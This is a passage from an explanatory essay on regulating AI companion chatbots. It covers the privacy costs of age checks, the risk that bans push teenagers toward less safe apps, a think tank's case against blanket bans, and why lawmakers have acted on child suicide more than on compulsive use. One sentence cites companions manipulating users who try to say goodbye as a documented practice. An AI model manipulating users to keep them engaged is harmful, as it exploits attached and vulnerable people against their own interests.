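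Age checks affect everyone's privacy, including that of people who have nothing to do with children. In the Ipsos poll, support fell about as much when device makers such as Apple held the identity data as when platforms did. Companion chats make the problem worse, because a leak that linked them to passports could be devastating. In the Elon University survey, 39% of users had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people, and only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

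One reply is to check ages only where the risk is greatest. Under the British plan, a general chatbot would have to confirm that a user is over 18 only before enabling sexually explicit features, so adults who don't want those features could avoid the check. A complete ban on companions for minors, however, would require checking the age of everyone who uses one.

Bans may also drive users to worse products. CMS points to developers who sought out teenagers after Character.AI's ban, and warns that such services are quick to build, cheap to run and usually much less safe. This doesn't show how many teenagers switched. If 20 of every 100 banned teenagers switched to an app three times as harmful, total harm would still fall by 40%, but if 50 switched, it would rise by 50%. Nobody can say whether the ban helped overall without knowing how many switched and how harmful the new apps are.

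Rules that apply to every provider would reduce this problem, though small foreign sites might ignore the rules unless app stores and payment firms cut those sites off.

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, sees the rush to legislate as another moral panic. She argues that age verification and blanket bans didn't work for social media, and that companies would struggle to follow differing state laws. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls help only if parents know what their child is using, and even Sewell Setzer's therapist had never heard of Character.AI. Her case for targeted safeguards is stronger, since a rule against companions manipulating users who try to say goodbye would address a documented practice without taking away anyone's companion.

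### What has moved lawmakers

Lawmakers have responded far more to harm to children than to the abuse of chatbots. The Senate committee's vote, California's extra protections for minors and Britain's June plan all followed concern about suicide, self-harm or sexual content involving young people. None of the laws and bills described here would require a companion to object when an adult degrades it. The proposed British review of abusive role-play comes closest, but its purpose is to protect women and girls.

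Compulsive use has influenced legislation less, and less consistently, than suicide has. Politicians often mention addiction, but California dropped its rule on engagement, and the surviving American measures rely on reminders. China's draft is the clearest attempt to regulate design. Suicide may be easier to legislate on because lawmakers can require companies to refer people to a crisis line, whereas a rule against excessive engagement requires someone to decide how much is too much.

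The order of priorities roughly matches the evidence, which is stronger for harm to users than for carry-over. But victims have probably influenced the politics more than research has, because bereaved parents can testify to a committee, while the supposed victims of carry-over are hard to identify.

Any forecast of the next backlash is a guess. Public anger about people abusing chatbots could return if a violent offender was found to have rehearsed the crime with an AI companion, even though one such case would be weak evidence that companions cause violence. Users might organise on a larger scale if age checks or bans began to affect adults' companions, because the people most attached to them would lose the most.
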